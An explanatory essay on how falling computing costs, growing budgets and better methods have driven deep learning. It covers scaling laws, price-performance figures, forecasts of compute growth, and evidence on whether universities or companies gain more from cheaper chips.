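# Falling computing costs and deep learning: whether they will keep driving progress, and how the gains divide between universities and companies

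## What computing costs are and why deep learning depends on them

In deep learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Chatbots, machine translation and image recognition all use it. The learning takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and arithmetic has been getting cheaper for as long as electronic computers have existed. Developers now train far larger systems than they did in 2012, partly because each operation costs less and partly because they buy many more operations. People disagree about how much further falling costs can advance the field and about who benefits from them.

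### Training and running a neural network

Deep learning uses neural networks, programs that carry out a long chain of multiplications and additions. The result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) compares to knobs. During training, a computer passes a batch of examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with the next batch. For a language model, the examples are pieces of text called tokens, four of which make about three English words, and the task is to predict the next token.

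After training, the parameters stay fixed. Running the model, called inference, means using those parameters to compute an answer from new input. Some developers publish the parameters of their models so that anyone can download and run them. These are usually called open-weight models. Other developers keep the parameters private and sell access.

Anyone can estimate on paper how much calculation both steps take. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations in a transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Running one takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about 6, because working out the adjustments takes about 4 on top of the forward pass's 2. Chinchilla, a 2022 model from the company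 DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training needed about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists it at 5.8 × 10²³. This total is the model's training compute. "Compute" by itself means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, or the capacity to do it.

Most of the multiplications in a neural network do not depend on one another, so a chip that performs thousands of them at once finishes much sooner than one that performs a few at a time. The graphics processing unit (GPU), which works this way, was originally built to render video, and machine learning researchers began using it around 2010 (Coyle and Hampton 2023, *Twenty-first century progress in computing*). Google later designed its tensor processing unit (TPU) specifically for the matrix calculations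 of machine learning. The term "AI chip" covers GPUs, TPUs and any other processor built or adapted for deep learning. Epoch AI keeps data on more than 180 AI chips.

In 2012, a team at the University of Toronto used cheap chips to train AlexNet, a deep-learning network for image recognition. Training on 1.2 million labelled photographs took five to six days with two GTX 580 graphics cards, which Nvidia sold for playing computer games. Epoch AI puts the whole run at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about half a trillion operations per second on each card. AlexNet won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The team wrote that the cards' memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate limited the network's size, and that they expected better results simply from waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

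Training Grok 3, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data. That is roughly a billion times as much as AlexNet took, and a single high-end graphics card running at full speed would need some 420,000 years to do it. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. It has grown about as fast for frontier models, which are those among the most capable or most compute-intensive at the time of their release. Epoch AI puts GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4, from 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵.

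### Why larger training runs give better models

Developers would have little reason to buy all this arithmetic if it did not improve the models, and the evidence that it does is unusually regular. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, a number that shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the next token. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss followed a power law:

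L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C the training compute and C₀ a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, an 11 percent reduction. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The pattern held while compute grew by a factor of about a hundred million. The researchers saw no flattening at the highest compute levels, though they pointed out that the curve has to flatten before the loss reaches zero.

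They were less right about how to divide the compute. Their advice was to put most of any increase into a larger model and only a little into more text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in step. To check this they took the compute budget of an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, and spent it on a model a quarter of the size with four times the text. That was Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher. Their formula separates the two ingredients:

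L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the minimum loss, which no amount of compute can reduce. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them badly because the fitting software had stopped too early. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. With the corrected constants (E = 1.82), a model of Chinchilla's size and data has a predicted loss of 1.97, and ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, lowers it to 1.92. That reduction is under 3 percent of the total loss but a third of the gap between the loss and E, so it can look trivial or substantial depending on which figure one reports.

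*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local empirical models because their slope can differ from one experimental setting to another. A model's skills also don't always improve in step with its loss. Small language models failed at three-digit addition that larger ones did easily, and researchers still argue over whether such jumps are real or result from how tests are scored. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it doesn't account for the cost of running the model. A developer who expects millions of users may therefore train a smaller model on far more text than this ratio implies, spending more on training to reduce the cost of each answer.

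### The long fall in the cost of computing

Computing costs had been falling for a very long time before AlexNet used its two graphics cards. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) estimates that the cost of a standard calculation, adjusted for inflation, fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. He collected prices and speeds for 253 devices and compared them all with a person calculating by hand. One unit of computing power is that of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He spread each machine's price over its life, assuming a real interest rate of 10 percent, depreciation of 10 percent a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and added running costs where he could estimate them.

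Nearly all of that came after a break in the trend around 1944. Mechanical calculators had helped before then. In a 1909 comparison by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine worked six times as fast as a clerk without one. But before the Second World War, even the best machines were only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. Nordhaus gives logarithmic rates of decline of 37 percent a year for 1945 to 1980 and 64 percent a year after 1980, which means the cost fell by about 31 percent and then 47 percent a year. It therefore halved roughly every two years in the first period and every thirteen months in the second. Nordhaus warns of large errors in the data before 1945, but even a threefold error would be small compared with a factor of seven trillion.

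Moore's law, in its usual modern form, is the claim that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often attribute the whole decline in computing costs to it, but the claim is narrower than that. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, started from manufacturing costs. Putting more components on one piece of silicon lowers the cost of each, up to the point where defects spoil too many of the chips. In 1965 the design with the lowest cost per component had about 50 components, and that number had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. That year, he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* page.

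Moore's law concerns how many components fit on a chip, which does not directly determine the speed or cost of a calculation. Nordhaus shows that the cost of computing began falling rapidly two decades before Moore wrote, and that between 1982 and 2001 computing performance grew 18 percent a year faster than Moore's law would have implied.

Coyle and Hampton extended the series to 2022 and found that the fall in costs had slowed, more sharply for general-purpose processors than for GPUs. Their logarithmic figures convert to a fall of about 19 percent a year in the cost of computation on general-purpose processors from 2005 to 2015, and only 3 percent a year from 2015 to 2022. On GPUs, which deep learning had moved to, the cost was still falling quickly in the later period, by about 17 percent a year, compared with about 28 percent in the earlier one.

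### Three prices

"The cost of computing" can mean at least three things, which need not move together. One is price-performance, the computing speed that one dollar of chip purchases buys, adjusted for inflation. It rises as computing gets cheaper, and Epoch AI (2026) estimates that it has recently grown 49 percent a year for AI chips. Published figures need careful reading. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for instance, uses each chip's theoretical top speed at 32-bit precision, while modern training mostly uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic. It also counts only the purchase price, not electricity, cooling or buildings.

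The rental price is what a customer pays to use one chip for one hour. It has to cover the chip, the electricity and the building, and it also changes with competition and current demand. Coyle and Hampton's index of British prices for Amazon's cloud computers fell fastest around the end of 2013, when new competition arrived.

Another measure is the price of a given capability, meaning what it costs to reach a fixed score on a fixed test. This price can fall without any change in hardware, because a better method lets a smaller model do the work or because a seller accepts a smaller profit. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that it has fallen five- to tenfold a year, far faster than chips have improved. They add that much of the progress on advanced tests came from using more expensive models. The best performance available may therefore cost more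 than ever, even as the price of matching earlier performance falls.

An invented example shows how the three can diverge. Suppose there is no inflation. Over one year, a manufacturer releases a better chip but cannot make enough of them, demand grows, and researchers find a way to pass a certain test with a quarter of the computation.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price of the newest chip | $20,000 | $30,000 |
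| Its top speed, in FLOP per second | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Price-performance, in FLOP per second per dollar | 50 billion | 83 billion |
| Rent for a year-1 chip, per hour | $2.00 | $2.60 |
| Time a year-1 chip needs to pass the test | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Price of passing the test | $2.00 | $0.65 |

Price-performance improved by two-thirds for people who buy chips, while rent rose by 30 percent for people who rent them. In the same year, the price of the capability fell by two-thirds for people who use the finished model. A statement that computing has become cheaper or more expensive therefore means little unless it specifies which price and what period it refers to.

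### From dollars to training compute

What links these prices to the size of a model is a simple identity:

training compute = dollars spent on computing × operations per dollar

For a developer who owns the chips, and leaving aside electricity and buildings, the last term breaks down further:

operations per dollar = top speed × share of top speed achieved × seconds of use ÷ chip price

A chip might cost $25,000, have a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and stay in service for four years, or about 126 million seconds. If it averaged 40 percent of its top speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, it would perform about 5 × 10²² FLOP over its life, or 2 × 10¹⁸ per dollar of its price. Chips worth $50 million would therefore perform 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4.

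Computing costs depend on how fast a chip runs in practice and how long it is used, as well as on its price-performance. If the chip achieves 20 percent of its top speed instead of 40, or if the owner scraps it after two years instead of four, operations per dollar halve, just as they would if the chip cost twice as much. Rented at $2 an hour, the same chip yields 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, and the same training run costs about $139 million.

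To finish 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,000 of these chips running at once. They cost $800 million to buy, and the $50 million covers only the sixteenth of their working life that the run uses. An organisation that can neither afford to buy that many chips nor find them to rent together cannot do a run of this size, however low the price per operation.

Training compute equals spending multiplied by operations per dollar, so if operations per dollar grow by half in a year and spending doubles, training compute triples. This identity does not include algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that let a model reach the same performance with less compute but leave the number of operations per dollar unchanged.

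The first question is whether cheaper computing will keep driving progress in deep learning, or whether operations per dollar will stall or become less important relative to spending and better methods. The second is whether universities or companies gain more when computing gets cheaper. The gains are the research capacity, results and investment that cheaper computing makes possible, and universities may gain more of one while companies gain more of another. A university group might produce more results on the chips it can afford while most of the new investment goes to companies. It might also fall further behind company researchers in available compute, a gap called the compute divide, even as its own capacity grows.

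## Three views on whether cheaper computing will keep driving progress

Cheaper computing, bigger budgets and better methods have all advanced deep learning, but people disagree about which matters most. Some expect cheaper computing to keep advancing deep learning, as it has advanced computing for decades. Others think this source of progress is running out. A third group thinks that since 2012, cheaper computing has mattered less than the other two factors.

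### Cheaper computing as the steady driver

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that methods that exploit computation work best in the long run, ultimately because the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. He reasons that within slightly more time than a research project takes, researchers have far more computation available. He also argues that two general methods, search and learning, keep improving with more computation, while programs that build in human knowledge improve at first and then level off.

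He cites several cases. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Twenty years later, a Go program succeeded by combining search with learning from games it played against itself. In a 1970s speech-recognition contest, statistical methods that used much more computation beat methods built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

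These cases support Sutton's claim about methods better than his claim about prices. He gives no rate of decline, and a winning team could have used more computation either because it had become cheap or because a sponsor paid for more. Yet his argument depends most on the claim about prices, because if the available computation stopped growing, human knowledge would, by his account, be one of the only ways left to improve performance.

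Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quantified that premise in 2020. Her biological anchors model estimates when a developer could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. It combines guesses about the compute such training would need, based on biological quantities such as the computing power of a human brain, with projections of how much hardware will get cheaper, budgets will grow and methods will improve. Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's reasoning with the forecasts of a later tournament.

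Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years from 2025. Prices had recently fallen more slowly than that, but a faster trend had lasted much longer and survived several changes of hardware. She also expected a one-off gain of about six times from specialised chips. Moving data accounted for 70 to 80 percent of a GPU's cost, so keeping memory closer to the arithmetic could cut total costs by a factor of three, and switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could give another factor of two. In the longer term, she counted on new technologies such as optical computing. She considered her hardware forecasts the most likely in the report to be "knowably mistaken" and trusted them only until about 2040.

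In 2022, Cotra raised her estimate for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. Corrections to her starting point account for the whole 9.5-fold increase. She had used a chip whose successor gave two to three times as much computing per dollar, and a public rental price two to three times what big companies pay. She had also assumed that developers got a third of a chip's top speed, when they were getting about half. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by a factor of 6 to 14.

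The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of several of the same quantities in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 superforecasters answered each relevant question, and the table gives their median answers.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters | What happened |
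|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (2022 update) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ by 2023, on Epoch AI's estimate |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years, at Epoch AI's recent rate of 49 percent a year |
| Compute cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Time for better methods to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years, for image classification | About 8 months, at a threefold gain a year |

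By 2023, Epoch AI's hardware estimate already lay outside the superforecasters' 90 percent range. Part of the gap came from the question, which asked for retail prices and so ignored bulk discounts. But many forecasters had also started from an old Wikipedia table and predicted future prices higher than buyers were already paying.

The superforecasters missed by more on spending. They expected it to double only every 8.4 years, from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the training cost of today's frontier systems at hundreds of millions of dollars, a level the superforecasters had not expected until about 2050. Cotra's $1 billion was too high, but much closer. Hadshar fed the tournament's answers into Cotra's model, which moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending contributed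 more to that delay than any other input in the comparison.

Cotra was therefore roughly right about hardware, and if anything too cautious about how fast prices would fall, but her overall forecast was wrong. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, traces most of the error to algorithmic progress, the input she had researched least. She had expected better methods to add about 30 percent a year, and they added about 200 percent. More compute and better methods together produced a 10.7-fold gain each year, instead of the 3.6-fold gain she expected. When John Crox put measured inputs into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. The price decline that Sutton's argument depends on did continue, but spending and methods had more effect on the pace of progress.

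### The case that the driver is running down

The opposing argument is that chips are improving more slowly than they used to, while each further gain in a model's performance takes disproportionately more computation. If both are true, the cost of progress rises faster than the price of computing falls, and deep learning will stall unless researchers find more efficient methods.

Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth argue that the economic cycle behind better chips has reversed. For decades, better general-purpose processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for the next improvement. Performance per dollar once improved by 48 percent a year, or 50-fold in a decade. From 2008 to 2013 it improved by 8 percent a year, a rate that only doubles it in a decade. Meanwhile, the cost of building and developing a leading-edge chip factory rose 13 percent a year, but the chip market grew 5 percent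 a year. The number of manufacturers at the leading edge fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by the mid-2010s.

When general-purpose processors improve more slowly, heavy users have a reason to switch to specialised ones. This takes their money out of the general-purpose market and slows improvement there further. Thompson and Spanuth calculate how many chips a buyer would need to justify a specialised design. For a chip twice as fast as a general-purpose one, the number was about a million when general-purpose processors improved by 48 percent a year, and 81,000 once they improved by 8 percent. For a chip 100 times as fast, it fell from 83,000 to 15,000.

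Deep learning benefits from this split because its calculations suit specialised hardware. Its market is also now far above those thresholds. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. The slowdown in general-purpose processors is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown in AI chips. But specialised chips still depend on the same factories. If Thompson and Spanuth's cost trends continued, there would be room for only one leading-edge manufacturer by some point between 2026 and 2032. They made this projection to show that the trends could not continue, and expected manufacturers to introduce new generations of chips more slowly instead.

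The argument about rising requirements comes from Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. Neural networks work well with more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the data. Training cost rises with both, and so at least as the square of the amount of data. In statistical theory, error falls at best with the square root of the amount of data. Halving the error thus takes four times the data and sixteen times the computation:

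computation ∝ performance⁴

Here performance is the inverse of the error, and in the best case computation rises with the fourth power of performance. The researchers gathered 1,058 papers to see what happened in practice. On ImageNet, the photograph collection used to test AlexNet, they estimated that computation rises with the ninth power of performance, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the exponent from 7 to 13.9. At that rate, halving the error takes 512 times as much computation. Differences in computation explained 43 percent of the variation in results.

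They then calculated what further progress would cost on 2020 hardware. The best ImageNet error rate was 11.5 percent, at a training cost of about $1 million. Reaching 5 percent would take 100,000 times the computation and cost about $100 billion. Reaching 1 percent would cost $10²⁰, more than the world's annual output. An exponential curve fitted the past data about as well but implied a cost of $10¹⁹ for 5 percent, a hundred million times the first estimate, so the dollar figures are unreliable. Costs also differed enormously between tasks. On a question-answering test, lowering the error from 4.6 to 2 percent would have cost only about $10 million.

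Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay the largest of these sums, and they expected computing needs to hold the field back soon unless methods became much more efficient. Over the next five years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 1,500-fold, from GPT-3 to Grok 3. Kaplan and colleagues found an even steeper power law for language models, in which halving the loss takes a million times the compute, but companies kept buying more because small reductions in loss came with useful new abilities. Methods also improved faster than the 2020 figures implied. Thompson and colleagues had estimated that three years of better methods were worth ten times the computation, whereas a threefold gain each year is worth 27 times over the same period.

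Sara Hooker, a former head of Cohere Labs who also worked at Google DeepMind, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance has become uncertain and is changing quickly. She cites small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of its parameters. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, her evidence that these are not flukes is the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for open-weight models.

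The examples show that parameter counts are a bad guide to quality. They are weaker evidence about compute, since a model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute to train as one with 176 billion if it is trained on 22 times as many tokens. And a small new model may beat a large old one because of better methods, which would make each operation more valuable rather than make further operations useless. Hooker also has a stake in the outcome, because she has founded a startup that TechCrunch's *Why Cohere's ex-AI research lead is betting against the scaling race* presents as a bet that other breakthroughs will matter more than scaling.

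The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that performance has improved predictably with scale across six orders of magnitude of model size. It also gives a case that fits Hooker's doubts: OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved technically about as much as scaling laws predicted, which suggests that such gains don't always justify a model's cost.

AI chips are still improving quickly, so the argument that cheaper computing is losing its power to drive progress depends mostly on its second premise, that further gains will keep requiring such steep increases in computation. Better methods have weakened that premise every year so far.

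### Budgets and methods ahead of cheaper chips

The argument for spending and methods starts with growth rates. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a seven-fold increase. From 1959 to 2012, training compute had doubled only about every two years, roughly as Sutton's argument would suggest.

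The post's chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from the 2012 image classifier to a Go program. OpenAI attributed the growth partly to better hardware but mainly to researchers who found ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Most of the results it counted from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, while the large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Thompson and colleagues note that a leading image classifier of 2019 trained for about as many days as AlexNet, but on about 1,000 TPUs instead of two GPUs.

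Better methods can often be discovered with little compute. OpenAI listed several important results that needed only modest amounts, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Training that model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). An earlier neural translation system had taken about 79, nearly 900 times as much. If most of the growth in compute comes from larger purchases, and small experiments can produce methods that make all later compute more useful, then future progress depends more on budgets and ideas than on the price of chips.

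This conclusion depends most on budgets continuing to grow faster than chips improve. OpenAI thought they could for several more years. The largest runs in 2018 used hardware costing only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Others doubted this from the start. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), a reply published within two months, called the growth "astoundingly fast".

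In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated in *AI and Compute* what training runs would cost if the trend continued. They used Google's cloud prices, at which one petaflop/s-day cost about $450. Training GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million if the chips ran at full speed, though they thought $4.6 million more realistic. On the trend, a run by the end of 2021 would have used just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million. By October 2024, a single run would have cost more than a year of the Apollo programme at its peak share of the economy, and by June 2026 more than the whole US gross domestic product.

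Cheaper chips would hardly delay the date when demand doubles every 3.4 months. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the cost would pass US GDP five months later, in November 2026. If it doubled every two years, the historical rate, the delay would still be less than a year, to May 2027. The supply of chips set a similar limit, since by the end of 2025 one model on the trend would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

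Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might have broken already. They were right about that trend. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, a training run in early 2025 would have used several hundred times as much as Grok 3. But part of the apparent slowdown may come from how the trend was measured. OpenAI had picked well-known results with unusually high compute, while *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which draws on a larger dataset, gives a doubling time of about six months for the whole period since 2010. OpenAI's forecast was about as accurate as Lohn and Musser's, since rapid growth did continue for several years, though at a slower rate than OpenAI had measured.

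Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would follow. They expected progress to rely more on efficient methods and specific applications than on larger runs, and CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported that growth in the largest models appeared to be slowing. But training compute still grew by a factor of more than four each year. Lohn and Musser had described a distant milestone, a model with 100 trillion parameters that would need 83,000 GPUs for a year and more than $2 billion. Their figures imply about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than xAI used for Grok 3 three years later. They had thought a nation-state could easily afford such a model, but a private company was the first to use that much compute. According to Epoch AI (2026), AI companies' combined annual revenues reached tens of billions of dollars in 2025, and the companies were building individual data centres that cost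 similar amounts.

They also doubted that better methods could make up for slower growth in compute. Between 2012 and 2018, better methods cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25, while the compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold. That comparison understated progress in methods, as did Cotra's forecast, which relied on similar data. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, and Astral Codex Ten cites later research that found progress was up to ten times faster on harder tasks.

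### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on four factual questions. The first is how fast prices are falling, and estimates differ even for a single chip. Lohn and Musser found that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, offered only 5 percent more operations per dollar than its predecessor, the V100. Cotra put the improvement at two to three times. Lohn and Musser were comparing cloud prices for 32-bit arithmetic, and they noted that the newest chips trained models two to three times as fast as those of 2017 when using less precise numbers. The larger figure is the relevant one for someone training a neural network. But developers can remove only so many bits before the model gets worse, so a price decline that relies on lower precision will not last indefinitely.

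How far prices can fall depends on physics and manufacturing. Cotra's model allows up to 10²⁴ operations per dollar, about 260,000 times her figure for 2025. At her rate of decline, prices would reach that limit around 2070. Thompson and colleagues expect diminishing returns from specialised chips well before prices fall that far, and the researchers Tim Dettmers and Dan Fu have since taken opposite sides on how much room for improvement remains.

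It is hard to tell from growth rates alone how much of past progress came from cheaper chips. Dividing 300,000 by seven leaves a factor of about 43,000 for everything except Moore's law, but this assumes that spending does not depend on price. A laboratory that buys 1,000 chips might have bought none if each had cost ten times as much. Progress from better methods may also depend partly on computing power, since Thompson and colleagues suggest that finding those methods may take more of it.

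How long spending can grow matters to everyone in this debate because the size of the economy limits budgets. Cotra capped spending on a single training run at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, using the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as precedents. Once spending reached that cap, she assumed it would grow only as fast as that country's economy, at about 3 percent a year. Under her assumptions, compute per dollar would still be growing by about 32 percent a year at that point, so cheaper chips would supply nearly all further growth in training compute.

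## Three views on who gains, universities or companies

If computing keeps getting cheaper, university laboratories and large companies will both get more calculation for each dollar, but their budgets are very different, and researchers disagree about who will gain more. Some argue that companies take most of the gain because they can buy much more computing. Others point out that a small research group can now afford computing that only the richest could buy a few years ago. Many researchers, in both universities and companies, don't see a contest because they think universities and companies do different work.

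### Four measures of a gain

People on different sides of this argument often count different things, whether computing power, published results and their influence, people, or money. Universities can gain on each of these and still hold a smaller share of the total.

Suppose a university group spends the same amount on chips every year, after inflation, and starts with a hundredth of the compute that a company uses to train its largest model. If price-performance keeps rising 49 percent a year, after five years the group will have 7.3 times as much compute as it started with. If the company's training compute keeps growing 4.4-fold a year, it will have grown about 1,650-fold. The group will be able to run experiments seven times as large, but its compute will have fallen from a hundredth of the company's to less than a twenty-thousandth. It will have gained a lot if it studies problems of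 a fixed size, but will be much further from building a model like the company's.

Universities publish more AI papers than companies, but company papers have an outsized influence. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted papers on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks, and attributed 4,851 to 611 academic institutions and 1,425 to 163 companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and six leading American universities, and found that the companies published fewer papers but had an outsized citation impact.

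The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers through US Census Bureau employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019, though the number working elsewhere still rose if the field as a whole grew by more than 63 percent. In 2015 dollars, earnings of the top 1 percent in universities rose from $301,000 in 2001 to $392,000, while those of the top 1 percent in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million. The best-paid academics went from earning about half as much as their industry counterparts to about a fifth as much, and average academic salaries fell.

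The measures also affect one another. Researchers who leave universities for good publish 65 percent fewer papers a year on average, so their departures later reduce the number of published results.

### The case that companies take most of it

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) tested whether deep learning had concentrated research in fewer hands. Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences, and Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, and the other 47 covered subjects such as algorithms and mobile computing. A paper counted for every group that had at least one author on it, so a paper by Google and Stanford researchers counted for both companies and universities.

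Ahmed and Wahed treat AlexNet's victory in 2012 as a shock that affected mainly the AI conferences. To separate its effect from other changes over the same period, they estimated how many papers each group would have published at those conferences if deep learning had not taken off. Their method, generalized synthetic control, uses the other 47 conferences to construct a projection that matches the AI conferences' record before 2012 and continues past that year. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual numbers and the projection.

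The table gives that effect in papers per AI conference per year. The second column splits the credit for each paper among its authors and their employers. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Group | Full credit for each paper | Shared credit |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | +46.6 | +26.0 |
| 46 of the largest technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
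| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2* | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1* | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

Large companies outside the technology industry had no detectable gain. Smaller technology companies did gain, but when Ahmed and Wahed left out the ten largest technology companies, the effect for all companies fell from 47 papers to 20. Most of the increase came from collaboration with universities, which added about 41 papers per conference, compared with 8 more that companies published on their own. They worked mainly with universities in the top 50.

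Under both counting methods, the richest universities gained and those ranked below 200 lost, so the results don't show universities in general losing to companies. When every paper counted in full, the top 50 universities gained almost as much as the technology giants. Together, the five university groups gained about 24 papers with full credit but lost about 13 with shared credit, so whether universities gained overall depends on how joint papers are counted.

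"Lost" here means that they published less than the projection, which adjusts for the size of each conference, not less than before. Ahmed and Wahed estimate that universities ranked 201–300 publish about 13 more papers for every 100 added to a conference. If a conference grew by 500 papers, these universities would publish about 63 more. Subtracting the 14 they lost to deep learning leaves them with about 49 more papers than before, but a smaller share of the programme.

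The design gives decent support to the claim that deep learning caused the shift. Companies' share of papers was similar at AI and other conferences before 2012. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they pretended that the shock had hit software engineering conferences, or that it had happened in 2009. They also repeated the analysis with university rankings from 2011, in case success in AI had raised a university's rank, and the pattern held.

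Companies may have moved researchers into AI from other fields, which would lower their output at the comparison conferences and exaggerate the effect. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge this and reply that companies had been cutting back on published research in general. But if a company cut research in other fields while hiring in AI, the effect would be exaggerated in the same way.

The evidence that compute caused the divide is weaker. Ahmed and Wahed measure compute using OpenAI's estimate for the best-known models of each year, which gives every organisation the same yearly figure. As that figure rose, company papers increased much faster than papers from top universities, but pay, private datasets and corporate hiring were growing in the same years, and a single yearly series cannot separate their effects from that of compute. In abstracts from one AI conference, Ahmed and Wahed found that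 authors at lower-ranked universities wrote less about GPUs and more about older methods and the cost of computation. Those authors may have lacked chips or colleagues who knew deep learning. Ahmed and Wahed themselves attribute the divergence only "in part" to compute, and cite a count of 180 professors whom large companies hired from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

The timing does fit an explanation based on compute. AlexNet needed only two gaming cards, which a low-ranked university could have bought. The effect for large technology companies was small until 2014, grew sharply from 2016 as researchers began training on many more chips at once, and reached about 180 additional papers per conference in 2019.

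Cheaper research tools haven't always favoured rich institutions. Ahmed and Wahed cite earlier research finding that Bitnet, a forerunner of the internet, helped researchers at mid-ranked universities more than those at elite ones. A university needed only one connection to benefit from Bitnet, whereas a neural network keeps improving as its owner adds chips. Cheaper chips therefore let everyone start building neural networks, but they also give the biggest buyers a reason to buy more.

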